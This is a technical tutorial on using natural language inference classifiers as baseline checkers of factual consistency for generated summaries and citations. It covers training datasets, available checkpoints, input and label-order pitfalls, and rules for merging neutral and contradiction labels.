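# Using off-the-shelf natural language inference classifiers as baselines for factual consistency checking

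## What entailment classifiers do and why they are used to check consistency

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another that is taken as given (the premise). The label is entailment if the premise supports the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise does neither. An entailment classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of this task. For each pair, it outputs three probabilities that add up to one: p_E for entailment, p_N for neutral and p_C for contradiction.

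Researchers built these classifiers mainly to find out how much of a sentence's meaning a model can capture, but the classifiers can also check generated text against its source. Software that summarises articles or answers questions from documents often produces fluent sentences that the document does not support. If the document is the premise and the generated text is the hypothesis, p_E roughly measures whether the document supports the text. This score has become a common baseline in research on factual consistency because it requires no new training.

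*TRUE* (2022), which compares consistency metrics on eleven datasets, gives an example of an error from the summaries collected for *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020). The source, a short news item, says that the American conservative Phyllis Schlafly died at her home in Missouri, aged 92. The automatic summary reads, "US conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly has died at the age of 87." The correct label is contradiction, because she could not have been both 92 and 87 when she died. If a summary instead said that she died at her home in Missouri after a long illness, the correct label would be neutral, because the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim about an illness.

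### What counts as consistent

Both summaries are factually inconsistent under the definition in *TRUE*, which requires all the factual information in a text to agree with the factual information in its source. Only the source counts. Schlafly may well have been ill for years, but a summary that says so is inconsistent because the source does not mention it. If the newspaper got her age wrong, a summary that repeats the wrong age is still consistent. The argument for being this strict is that people with different knowledge and beliefs will disagree about what is true of the world, but everyone can read the source. The definition also separates consistency checking from fact checking, which tests a claim against all available knowledge (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*).

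*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) argues against this strict definition, saying that a summary may add outside knowledge if it is correct, since human writers do this all the time. The paper's data support the claim about human writers. Three annotators checked one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for their articles, and in 76.9% of the summaries all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. Under the strict definition, most of these summaries are inconsistent, though they were presumably true. The dispute matters less for machine-written summaries, because more than 90% of what the systems added from outside the article was wrong.

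Under the strict definition, a text is consistent if its source entails it, which closely matches NLI. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) sort errors the same way in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*. They call a fact that the source contradicts an intrinsic error (the age of 87) and a fact on which the source is neutral an extrinsic error (the long illness).

Entailment and factual consistency differ when a text contains things that are not factual claims. *TRUE* excludes opinions and chit-chat from its definition of consistency, so they cannot make a text inconsistent, but an entailment classifier does not exclude them. One chatbot reply in the study opens with "I've never heard of stamps" and then correctly explains what philately is. No encyclopedia passage can entail the first half, so a classifier that judges the reply as a whole is liable to give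 it a low score. Personal remarks like this caused the problem in 10 of the 62 dialogue replies in the study's manual error analysis, though the problem rarely arises in news summaries.

### The datasets behind the classifiers

What a classifier treats as entailment depends on the examples it learned from, and most classifiers learned from some mixture of five datasets.

The oldest of these datasets is SNLI, a Stanford corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. If the original caption describes two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is labeled entailment, a caption about puppies running to catch a stick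 is labeled neutral, and one about pets sitting on a couch is labeled contradiction.

Because captions are short and concrete, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure on ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports. The resulting corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs.

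ANLI was designed to be hard for classifiers. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write hypotheses that a strong classifier would get wrong, trained a new classifier on the results and repeated this for three rounds. The resulting dataset has 162,865 training examples, and its premises are short passages instead of single sentences. A classifier trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 90.8% on MNLI but 31.1% on ANLI, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

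The other two come from fact verification, where the premise is a piece of evidence and the hypothesis is a claim. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia and marked as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, which correspond roughly to the three NLI labels. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a dataset of over 400,000 claim-evidence pairs drawn largely from edits to Wikipedia. The two versions of an edited sentence are almost identical, but only one supports the claim. For example, one edit changed the sales of the Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so only the later version supports the claim that Prius sold more than 5 million. When the evidence changed like this, a classifier trained on FEVER changed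 its verdict in only 56% of cases, compared with 86% when VitaminC was added to the training data. This sensitivity is useful for checking generated summaries, which often contain wrong numbers, such as Schlafly's age.

The people who labelled these datasets did not apply the strict definition of consistency. SNLI and MNLI annotators were instructed to rely on both the premise and their knowledge of the world. By that standard, the Schlafly item entails that she died in the American Midwest, although the source gives only the state. The FEVER guidelines allow less outside knowledge. Under them, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships and annotators are not supposed to use their own knowledge. Annotators also agree least on the neutral label. When Bowman and colleagues had other workers relabel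 part of SNLI, agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

### Two early experiments

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, were the first to use entailment classifiers to choose between summaries. They had crowdworkers check 100 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from each of three recent systems, and found errors in 8%, 25% and 26% of them. One incorrect summary included the phrase "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". A sentence counted as incorrect if it contradicted the article or added something the article did not contain, so in entailment terms, contradiction and neutral were both errors.

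A summariser typically holds many candidate summaries in memory while it searches for the most probable one, and then outputs only the top candidate. The idea was to rescore the candidates and output the one with the best support. For a summary S with n sentences s₁ to sₙ, and a document D made up of sentences d, the score was

σ(S) = (1/n) · Σⱼ max_{d ∈ D} p_E(d, sⱼ)

Here p_E(d, sⱼ) is the entailment probability with d as premise and sⱼ as hypothesis. Each summary sentence's score is its highest entailment probability from any document sentence, because one supporting sentence is enough. The summary's score is the average of these sentence scores, because every summary sentence needs support.

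Falke and colleagues tested five entailment classifiers by using them to rerank a summariser's candidate summaries. Workers labelled five candidates for each of 200 articles. For 107 articles, the five included both a correct and an incorrect summary, and the summariser's own ranking put an incorrect one first in 42.1% of these cases. Falke and colleagues also ran a simpler test with 373 source sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and counted how often the incorrect one scored at least as high as the correct one.

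| Ranking by | Accuracy on NLI itself | Incorrect summary ranked first | Incorrect sentence scored as high or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser's own order | – | 42.1% | – |
| Chance | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention | 86.4% (SNLI) | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 73.7% (MNLI) | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | 88.5% (SNLI) | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | 70.3% (MNLI) | 38.3% | 41.3% |
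| BERT-base | 83.6% (MNLI) | 28.0% | 35.9% |
| Human judges | – | – | 16.1% |

Reranking with two of the five classifiers made the summaries worse, including one that scored 86.4% on its own NLI test. The order of the classifiers also changes depending on the measure. In a final test on 100 new articles, reranking with ESIM raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%, because it replaced 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones and only 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones.

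Later papers cite that increase as evidence that the approach failed, but a difference of three summaries in a hundred is too small to show that reranking does harm. It does show that reranking didn't bring the hoped-for gain. ESIM was also not the best classifier in the study. BERT-base, a pretrained language model further trained on MNLI, had cut the errors by a third on the first set of articles, but it was not available when the team ran the final test.

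All five classifiers gave an entailment probability of at least 96% to the incorrect summary sentence "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". According to the source sentence, a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. Nearly every word of the summary is in the source, and Falke and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were relying on word overlap. They also blamed the shift from captions and MNLI's genres to newswire. Training data in which such shortcuts do not work might help with the first problem, and *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (2020) reported that classifiers trained on ANLI picked out the correct summaries more often.

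Maynez and colleagues got a more encouraging result a year later. They trained BERT-Large, a bigger version of the same model, on MNLI and computed p_E using the whole article as premise and the summary as hypothesis. Three annotators judged the summaries of 500 BBC articles, each of which had four machine-written summaries and the journalist's own. The rank correlation between p_E and the human judgements of faithfulness was 0.431, which is only moderate but much higher than for any other method they tried. The correlation was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, the usual measure of word overlap with a human-written reference summary, and 0.044 for a method based on generating and answering questions.

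Maynez and colleagues also tried using p_E to select summaries. Choosing whichever of the four machine summaries had the highest p_E gave a faithful summary 31.5% of the time, against 26.9% for the best single system, but ROUGE-1 dropped from 38.42 to 35.93. They also warned that p_E is easy to game. An article always entails its own first sentence, so a system that copies that sentence gets a top score without summarising anything. A high p_E is evidence that a text is consistent, but it doesn't measure the text's quality.

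One team failed where the other had some success partly because they used different classifiers, and BERT did reasonably well in both studies. The differences in the summaries' errors probably mattered too. Most of the BBC summaries contained material that was absent from the article, whereas errors in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were rarer and often joined the wrong subject to the wrong object, which leaves the word overlap intact.

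### Off-the-shelf classifiers as baselines

All of these classifiers were off-the-shelf, meaning that they had been trained on NLI pairs and not on summaries marked consistent or inconsistent. In one further experiment, Maynez and colleagues trained their classifier on their own faithfulness labels, so it was no longer off-the-shelf. The share of faithful selections rose only from 31.5% to 31.7%. The distinction is less clear for FEVER and VitaminC, because *TRUE* uses both as tests of consistency. A classifier trained on either dataset is not off-the-shelf when it is tested on that dataset.

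A baseline is a score that a new method should beat to justify its extra complexity. An entailment classifier makes a good baseline because it is cheap to run and anyone with the same checkpoint (the file containing a particular trained model) and input settings can reproduce its score. Human labels are neither cheap nor repeatable. Falke and colleagues paid nine crowdworkers $0.20 each per summary, or $1.80 in total, and they would have to pay again to label a new set of summaries.

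Kryściński and colleagues used the baseline this way. They trained a checker called FactCC on artificially corrupted news sentences and compared it with a BERT model trained on MNLI. On 503 summary sentences, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.15% and the MNLI model 51.51%, where random guessing would score 50%. But the MNLI model had two disadvantages. They had removed the neutral examples from its training data, so it had never seen a case like Schlafly's long illness, and it had to judge each sentence against a whole article after learning from pairs of single sentences. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, in *SUMMAC*, later attributed much of the early failure of NLI models to this mismatch between sentences and articles, and *TRUE* found a much larger NLI model among the strongest metrics it tested. A wide margin over a badly built baseline is weak evidence that a new method is good,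 and the same caution applies to newer checkers such as TrueTeacher, which learns from summaries labelled by a large language model.

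## Choosing a classifier and preparing its input

The training data and the input both weakened Kryściński and colleagues' baseline, and anyone using a ready-made classifier has to get them right too. Input mistakes are hard to notice because they usually produce plausible numbers instead of an error message.

### The main checkpoints

Most published entailment classifiers are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models along with short descriptions called model cards. Some of these classifiers are encoders, which process the premise and hypothesis together and output a score for each label. Others build on T5, a Google model that generates text from text, so they output the label as a 1 or a 0.

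Most of the encoders belong to the RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, both successors of BERT. Facebook AI's *roberta-large-mnli*, on Hugging Face, was trained only on MNLI. Nie's *roberta-large-snli_mnli_fever_anli_R1_R2_R3-nli* has the same architecture but was also trained on SNLI, FEVER and ANLI. Laurer's *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli* was trained on 763,913 pairs, according to a copy of its model card on GitCode. Laurer's *DeBERTa-v3-large-mnli-fever-anli-ling-wanli* is larger and adds two more NLI datasets. On Hugging Face, *cross-encoder/nli-deberta-v3-large* has the same base model but was trained only on SNLI and MNLI. *ModernBERT-base-nli*, also on Hugging Face, uses a newer encoder and was trained on more than 100 tasks. The most recent is Mashiach's *DeBERTa Large fine tuned on ANLI* (2026).

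The T5 models are much bigger. *TRUE* fine-tuned T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters, on ANLI for 25,000 steps with 32 examples per step, or about five passes through the training set. Google's t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture on Hugging Face is a different model, trained in a similar way but on six other datasets instead of ANLI. Many papers call it "TRUE", which is misleading because the scores in *TRUE* are for the ANLI model. A third T5 checkpoint, Google's *TrueTeacher*, was also trained on summaries labelled by a language model, so it isn't off-the-shelf in the sense used here.

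| Checkpoint | Parameters | Training data | Output | Input length (tokens) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-large-mnli | 356M | MNLI | Three labels | 512 | MIT |
| roberta-large-snli_mnli_fever_anli_R1_R2_R3-nli | 356M | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Three labels | 256 | MIT |
| DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli | – | MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Three labels | 512 | MIT |
| DeBERTa-v3-large-mnli-fever-anli-ling-wanli | 435M | MNLI, FEVER, ANLI, LingNLI, WANLI | Three labels | – | MIT |
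| cross-encoder/nli-deberta-v3-large | 435M | SNLI, MNLI | Three labels | – | – |
| ModernBERT-base-nli | – | Over 100 tasks, including MNLI, ANLI, FEVER and PAWS | Three labels | – | – |
| deberta-large-anli | – | ANLI | Three labels | 128 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| T5-11B from *TRUE* | 11B | ANLI | Entailment probability | 2,048 | – |
| t5_xxl_true_nli_mixture | 11B | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, SciTail, PAWS, VitaminC | 1 or 0 | 4,096 | – |
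| t5_11b_trueteacher_and_anli | 11B | ANLI, machine-labelled summaries | 1 or 0 | 2,048 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |

The input lengths are limits that developers or researchers have used in practice. A dash marks a value missing from the documentation's text. The encoders' parameter counts come from PromptLayer's listings for *roberta-large-mnli* and *DeBERTa-v3-large-mnli-fever-anli-ling-wanli*. The MIT licence allows commercial use, but CC BY-NC 4.0 does not.

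A recent release date is a poor reason to pick a checkpoint. Mashiach's model had two downloads in the month its card reports, compared with 4,360 for ModernBERT-base-nli and 3,677 for the mixture model. Mashiach's model also has a 128-token limit, which is too short for most news articles. Researchers still use the older encoders. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested roberta-large-mnli, and *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) used a DeBERTa-v3-base model with the same training data as Laurer's.

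Many model cards for encoders advertise "zero-shot classification", which sorts texts into topics such as travel or cooking by testing whether a text entails a sentence about each topic. A model tuned for this is not necessarily better at checking the consistency of summaries, which is close to the original NLI task. *deberta-v3-large-mnli-fever-anli-ling-wanli-binary*, on Hugging Face, is a two-label classifier trained only on NLI data. Its developer generally recommends a successor with broader training, but notes that the NLI-only model may be better for tasks close to the original NLI task.

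### What size and training data buy

*TRUE* compares metrics by ROC AUC, the percentage probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. T5-11B trained on ANLI averaged 81.5, and T5-Large, a much smaller model with the same training data, averaged 76.8. Using a larger model improved BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, by only 1.3 points.

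The extra 4.7 points require a much larger model. T5-11B's weights take up about 22 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, whereas the weights of ynie's *roberta-large-snli_mnli_fever_anli_R1_R2_R3-nli* take up 1.42 GB. When Mody ran the mixture model on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre processor, it classified 6,015 pairs in 419 seconds, or about 14 per second. That is fast enough for a benchmark but slow for filtering millions of summaries.

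A classifier's training data can matter more than its size, and the best choice of data depends on the texts being checked. Ding and colleagues tested eight automatic scoring methods on four datasets in which people had judged whether the cited evidence supports a generated answer. On AttributedQA, which has short claims, roberta-large-mnli had the highest ROC AUC, at 90.4. On LFQA, which has long answers and long evidence, its score fell to 53.1, barely above chance, while a classifier trained on FEVER reached 72.0. Doubling roberta-large-mnli's input limit from 256 to 512 tokens didn't help (52.7), so the short limit was not the main cause. Long answers alone don't explain the drop either, because roberta-large-mnli was again the best method on HAGRID, which also has long answers but much shorter evidence.

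The method with the best average on published benchmarks may not be the best one for a new dataset. Ding and colleagues tested this by choosing a method on three of their datasets and testing it on the fourth. On average, the chosen method scored 17.2 points below the best method for the held-out dataset, and 6 points below using roberta-large-mnli every time. Four datasets are few, but the result is a good reason to label a sample of one's own texts before choosing a checkpoint.

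### Overlap between training and test data

The mixture model was trained on FEVER, PAWS and VitaminC, three of the eleven datasets in *TRUE*, so it is not an off-the-shelf, or zero-shot, baseline on them. A fair test can use only the other eight, five for summarisation and three for dialogue. The ANLI model's published average of 81.5 is not comparable because it covers those eight datasets plus PAWS. Without PAWS, its average is 80.8.

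The advantage from overlap can be large. On VitaminC, T5-11B trained on ANLI scored 88.3, while the classifier in *SUMMAC*, which was trained on VitaminC, scored 97.9. *TRUE* leaves VitaminC and FEVER out of every metric's average for this reason. Overlap can also be indirect. Some VitaminC examples are revised FEVER examples, so Ding and colleagues used roberta-large-mnli as their clean classifier for VitaminC. It scored 81.1, against 89.4 for a classifier trained on FEVER. Some of that difference may be real skill, since training on FEVER involves comparing claims with evidence, but we can't tell how much from the VitaminC score alone.

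A developer might accept the overlap anyway, because training on a dataset like PAWS should make a better checker. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. In one sentence of a pair, Tommy Lee produced the tracks and Michael Beinhorn played the drums, and in the other they swapped roles. A classifier that relies on shared words fails on such pairs, as the classifiers in Falke and colleagues' study did with the house that "was built for inspection". After training on PAWS, however, the developer can't use it to show that the checker has improved.

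The worst case is a classifier that has seen the test items. The Hugging Face model `xlm-roberta-large-snli_mnli-t_fever_r1_r2_r3` was trained on the training, development and test portions of FEVER, and *TRUE* uses the development portion as its test set. The training data for `ModernBERT-base-nli` includes FEVER, PAWS and `seahorse_summarization_evaluation`, a collection of human ratings of summaries. The model may be a good checker, but it is hard to call it a baseline with no training on judging summaries.

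### From two texts to a probability

The premise should be the original source text, not a condensed version of it. Mody tested systems that shorten retrieved passages before a language model uses them to answer a question with citations. With one summarising system, 86% of citations passed a support test when the premise was the summary, but only 12% passed when it was the original passages. Some of that gap may come from Mody's method of tracing summaries back to passages, which can miss support spread over several of them. Still, if the checker is given only the summary, it will pass claims that match the summary but not the source.

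For an encoder, the program passes premise and hypothesis to the tokenizer as a pair. The tokenizer turns them into tokens and marks where one text ends and the other begins. The model returns three raw scores, z_E, z_N and z_C, and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_E = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C))

With scores of 2, 1 and −1, for example, p_E is about 0.71. The sample code for cross-encoder/nli-deberta-v3-large skips the softmax and picks the label with the highest raw score. This gives the same label, but anyone who needs p_E has to apply the softmax.

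A T5 model needs both texts in a single string, with the two field names written out exactly as in its training data:

`premise: PREMISE_TEXT hypothesis: HYPOTHESIS_TEXT`

The simplest way to use the model is to let it write its answer, but a bare 1 or 0 cannot rank two texts that both get a 1. Google's sample code for the TrueTeacher checkpoint shows how to get a graded score, and the same steps suit the mixture model:

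1. Give the model the input string, plus a padding token as the start of its output.
2. Take the scores for the first output token. There is one score for every token in the model's vocabulary.
3. Apply a softmax across the whole vocabulary.
4. Read off the probability of the token "1", which serves as p_E.

The probabilities of "1" and "0" may not add up to one, because the model can also assign some probability to other tokens. When Mody had the mixture model generate its answers, 122 of the 6,015 outputs (2.03%) were neither 1 nor 0, and 103 of those were empty. Mody counted all 122 as not entailed, but an empty answer is poor evidence that the source fails to support a claim.

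The premise (the source) comes before the hypothesis (the text being checked), so if the source is long, a program that truncates the input at the end cuts the hypothesis first. Mody avoided this by shortening only the premise.

### Two mistakes that raise no error

Encoders return their three scores in a fixed order, and the order differs between checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | First score | Second score | Third score |
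|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| cross-encoder/nli-deberta-v3-large | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| xlm-roberta-large-xnli | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |

The last of these is joeddav's (2020) multilingual classifier, *xlm-roberta-large-xnli*. If a script written for Laurer's DeBERTa model reads the first score as entailment and someone switches it to the cross-encoder model, it will report p_C as if it were p_E, and the summary that gets Phyllis Schlafly's age wrong will look well supported. An ROC AUC far below 50 is a typical symptom of this error. Switching from the cross-encoder to Laurer's model causes an error that is harder to spot, because the script then reports p_N, which is low for both supported and contradicted claims. Looking up the position of "entailment" in the checkpoint's configuration file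 is safer than hard-coding it.

The other mistake is to swap premise and hypothesis. "There is a black cat" entails "there is a cat", but not the reverse. If the summary is the premise and the article is the hypothesis, the classifier judges whether the summary supports everything in the article, which even a perfect summary doesn't, because it leaves things out. The reversed order is useful for checking whether a generated answer covers a fact from a reference answer. In that case the generated answer is the premise, the fact is the hypothesis, and p_E measures whether the fact is covered.

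A few pairs with obvious answers catch both mistakes. Most of these come from the sample code for the checkpoints above:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| A man is eating pizza | A man eats something | Entailment |
| there is a cat | there is a black cat | Neutral |
| there is a black cat | there is a cat | Entailment |
| Two women are embracing while holding to go packages. | The men are fighting outside a deli. | Contradiction |

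If the label order is wrong, at least two of the three labels will be mismatched. If the inputs are swapped, the two cat pairs will exchange results. For a T5 model, the probability of "1" should be high for the entailment pairs and low for the others. The test takes seconds and is worth repeating whenever the checkpoint changes. Passing it shows that the program handles the model's input and output correctly, but not that the model is accurate on real articles, which are much harder than these sentences.

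### Judging citations

The best-known use of the mixture model is probably ALCE, a benchmark for language models that answer questions and cite their sources. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) drew 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Models answered them from 100-word passages, with up to three citations per statement, and the mixture model then judged whether the passages supported the statements. Each passage in the premise starts with its title, which helps when an excerpt refers to its subject only as "he" or "it".

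Write φ(premise, hypothesis) for the model's verdict, 1 or 0. Let s be a statement and C the set of passages it cites. The statement has a citation recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1, with all the cited passages joined into one premise. Citation precision looks for padding. A cited passage c counts as irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the other passages support it without c:

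φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The recall condition is easy to omit in code. Mody found that an earlier version of the scoring program gave credit to individual citations even when the joined passages failed the recall check. On one dataset, fixing this error lowered precision from 0.56 to 0.51 for answers based on uncompressed passages.

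Gao and colleagues found that the model agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. Agreement is lower on precision because φ has no value for partial support. If one passage supports half of a statement and two others together support all of it, the first counts as irrelevant, although a reader might find it useful. Annotators accepted about a third of the citations that the metric flagged as irrelevant.

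The human labels also show that optimising for the classifier can raise its score more than it improves the answers. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one dataset, this raised the automatic recall score from 75.3 to 83.9. The human score rose about half as much, from 74.7 to 79.3.

Other papers soon adopted the method, including *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024). *ALiiCE* (2024) objects that the joined passages can exceed the classifier's input limit. Other work replaces the classifier with a general language model, which *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes as potentially more accurate and flexible. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), for example, uses a Qwen3 model as the judge.

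Researchers still use entailment classifiers for this work. *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (2026) scores citations with the TrueTeacher checkpoint. Mody, writing in September 2026, still uses ALCE's definitions, with a DeBERTa model as the main judge and the mixture model as a check on 200 questions. Both judges scored citations much lower against the original passages than against compressed text, and this agreement makes the finding more credible. But they often disagreed on individual cases. In one set of 1,000 decisions about whether a passage supported a piece of compressed text, they agreed only 50.3% of the time, and Mody had no human labels to show which was right.

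## Merging neutral and contradiction into "not entailed"

An entailment classifier returns three probabilities, but a consistency check only has to separate texts that the source supports from texts that it doesn't. The standard solution is to merge neutral and contradiction into one label, "not entailed". Because the three probabilities add up to one, the merged label has the probability

p_N + p_C = 1 − p_E

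Both faulty Schlafly summaries are labeled "not entailed", since the one with the wrong age is a contradiction and the one with the long illness is neutral. A checker that looked only for contradictions would miss the long illness.

*Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a task called entailment verification, which asks whether a premise directly confirms a hypothesis. The task has two labels, "support" and "not support", and the paper converts ordinary NLI data by relabelling both neutral and contradiction as "not support". *AMR4NLI* (2023) merges the labels of its test sets in the same way.

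Researchers merge neutral and contradiction in three places: the human labels of a test set, the labels a classifier learns from, and the output of a three-label classifier.

### Merging the labels of a test set

*TRUE* reduces the labels of its 11 datasets to consistent and inconsistent. Four of the datasets originally had labels similar to NLI labels, and the others had error marks, ratings or yes/no judgements.

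| Dataset | Original labels | What counts as consistent | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Supported | 35.1% |
| VitaminC | Supported, refuted, neutral | Supported | 49.9% |
| DialFact | Supported, refuted, not enough information | Supported | 38.5% |
| BEGIN | Entailment, contradiction, and three kinds of neutral | Entailment | 33.7% |
| Q² | Consistent or not, one annotator per reply | Labels unchanged | 57.7% |
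| MNBM | Unsupported content or none, three annotators | Majority found none | 10.2% |
| FRANK | Error types for each sentence, three annotators | Majority found every sentence free of errors | 33.2% |
| QAGS (two datasets) | Consistent or not for each sentence, three annotators | Majority accepted every sentence | 48.1% and 48.5% |
| SummEval | Consistency rating from 1 to 5 | Every expert gave a 5 | 81.6% |
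| PAWS | Paraphrase or not | Paraphrase | 44.2% |

DialFact pairs claims from conversations with evidence from Wikipedia. BEGIN and Q² contain chatbot replies that should draw on a given passage, and MNBM is Maynez and colleagues' collection of BBC summaries.

Some of these conversions are debatable. BEGIN divides neutral into hallucinations, off-topic replies and generic replies, and all three become inconsistent. A generic reply may contain no factual claim, so labeling it inconsistent fits poorly with the definition in *TRUE*, which excludes chit-chat. *CHORD* (2026) treats a similar case the opposite way. Its judge sorts answers into correct, hallucination and abstention, then merges abstentions with the correct answers, because a model that declines to answer has not made anything up. In PAWS, a sentence that repeats half of its source is consistent with it but is not a paraphrase. The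 conversion works only because the non-paraphrases in PAWS usually contradict the other sentence.

Laban and colleagues also merge the intrinsic and extrinsic errors in the BBC summaries, but they do so because most of the material the systems added was wrong. This practical argument would be weaker for a summariser whose additions were usually true, whereas the strict definition does not depend on how often they are true.

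Merging can also make human labels more reliable. In *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), annotators graded sentences in biographies written by GPT-3 as accurate, slightly inaccurate or entirely inaccurate. On the 201 sentences with two annotators, agreement beyond chance was 0.595 with three grades and 0.748 after merging the two inaccurate ones. NLI uses different labels, but they have a similar weakness, since SNLI annotators agreed least on neutral.

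*TRUE* says that finer labels can be useful, but that anyone who publishes them should provide a rule for converting them to two labels. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has such a rule, which counts explicitly and implicitly supported texts as faithful, and fabricated and contradicting ones as unfaithful. The benchmark also has separate classes for ambiguous cases and for texts that depend on outside knowledge, which don't fit well in either group. For the entailment classifiers it tests, it maps entailment to faithful, and neutral and contradiction to unfaithful.

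All these conversions assume that the human labels measure whether the source supports the text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares this standard with factual correctness. Both standards accept a correct answer, and both reject an answer that contradicts the reference or adds a false detail. They differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks, which is an error only under the support standard. If Schlafly really had been ill for years, annotators checking for truth would accept that summary, and a classifier that correctly rejected it would be marked wrong.

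### Merging before training

A classifier can also learn from merged labels, so that it has only two outputs. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, a Google language model, in this way. Merging the labels lets the training data include datasets with only two labels, such as PAWS.

Merging the labels before training doesn't change which training pairs count as entailment, so an ideal classifier would give a text the same p_E whether it was trained with two labels or three. But a two-label classifier's output doesn't show whether a rejected text contradicts the source or adds to it, and no later step can recover that information.

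Merging keeps the neutral pairs in the training data and trains the classifier to reject them, whereas Kryściński and colleagues deleted those pairs.

Sanyal and colleagues also prompted general language models with the question of whether the hypothesis is correct given the premise, and computed

s = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

This score is reasonable because "No" is meant to cover everything the premise does not support, including neutral cases. The formula looks almost the same as p_E / (p_E + p_C), which some programs compute from a three-label classifier, but that denominator leaves out the neutral probability.

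### Turning three probabilities into a verdict

Four rules are common for a three-label classifier:

- Find the label with the highest probability and pass the text if it is entailment.
- Pass the text if p_E reaches a threshold, such as 0.5.
- Compute p_E / (p_E + p_C), which drops neutral, and compare the result with a threshold.
- Compute p_E − p_C and compare the result with a threshold.

Three invented cases show how much the choice matters. The probabilities are in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

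| Rule | Borderline text (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | Unsupported addition (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | Contradiction (0.10, 0.05, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest label | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| p_E | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| p_E / (p_E + p_C) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| p_E − p_C | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.75 |

The largest-label rule passes the borderline text because entailment is its most probable label. A threshold of 0.5 on p_E rejects it, because "not entailed" has a probability of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The largest-label rule compares entailment with neutral and contradiction separately, but adding the two first fits the question better because a text fails the check in either case. The rules can disagree only when p_E is between one third and one half, because entailment can't be the most probable label below that range and always is above it.

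The number of texts in that range depends on how extreme the classifier's probabilities are. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), which checks rewritten claims from dialogues, divides a classifier's raw scores by 4.96 before the softmax. It fits this number on DialFact so that the probabilities better match the human labels. The adjustment would lower a p_E of 0.90 to 0.47 if neutral and contradiction split the rest equally. Entailment would still be the most probable label, but p_E would fall below a threshold of 0.5.

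Dropping neutral is worse, because it passes the unsupported addition with a score of 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67. The rule ignores the 85% probability the classifier assigned to the source neither supporting nor contradicting the text. A higher threshold would not help, because it would also reject the borderline text, which scores only 0.64 despite having more than four times the entailment probability. The rule is a softmax over the raw scores z_E and z_C alone, so even a very high neutral score has no effect.

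The rule probably spread through sample code. Facebook's *bart-large-mnli* was downloaded almost three million times in the month its model card reports, and the card includes code with a comment that it discards neutral. That code is for zero-shot topic classification, not for checking summaries. Copying it into a consistency checker makes the checker miss nearly all added information.

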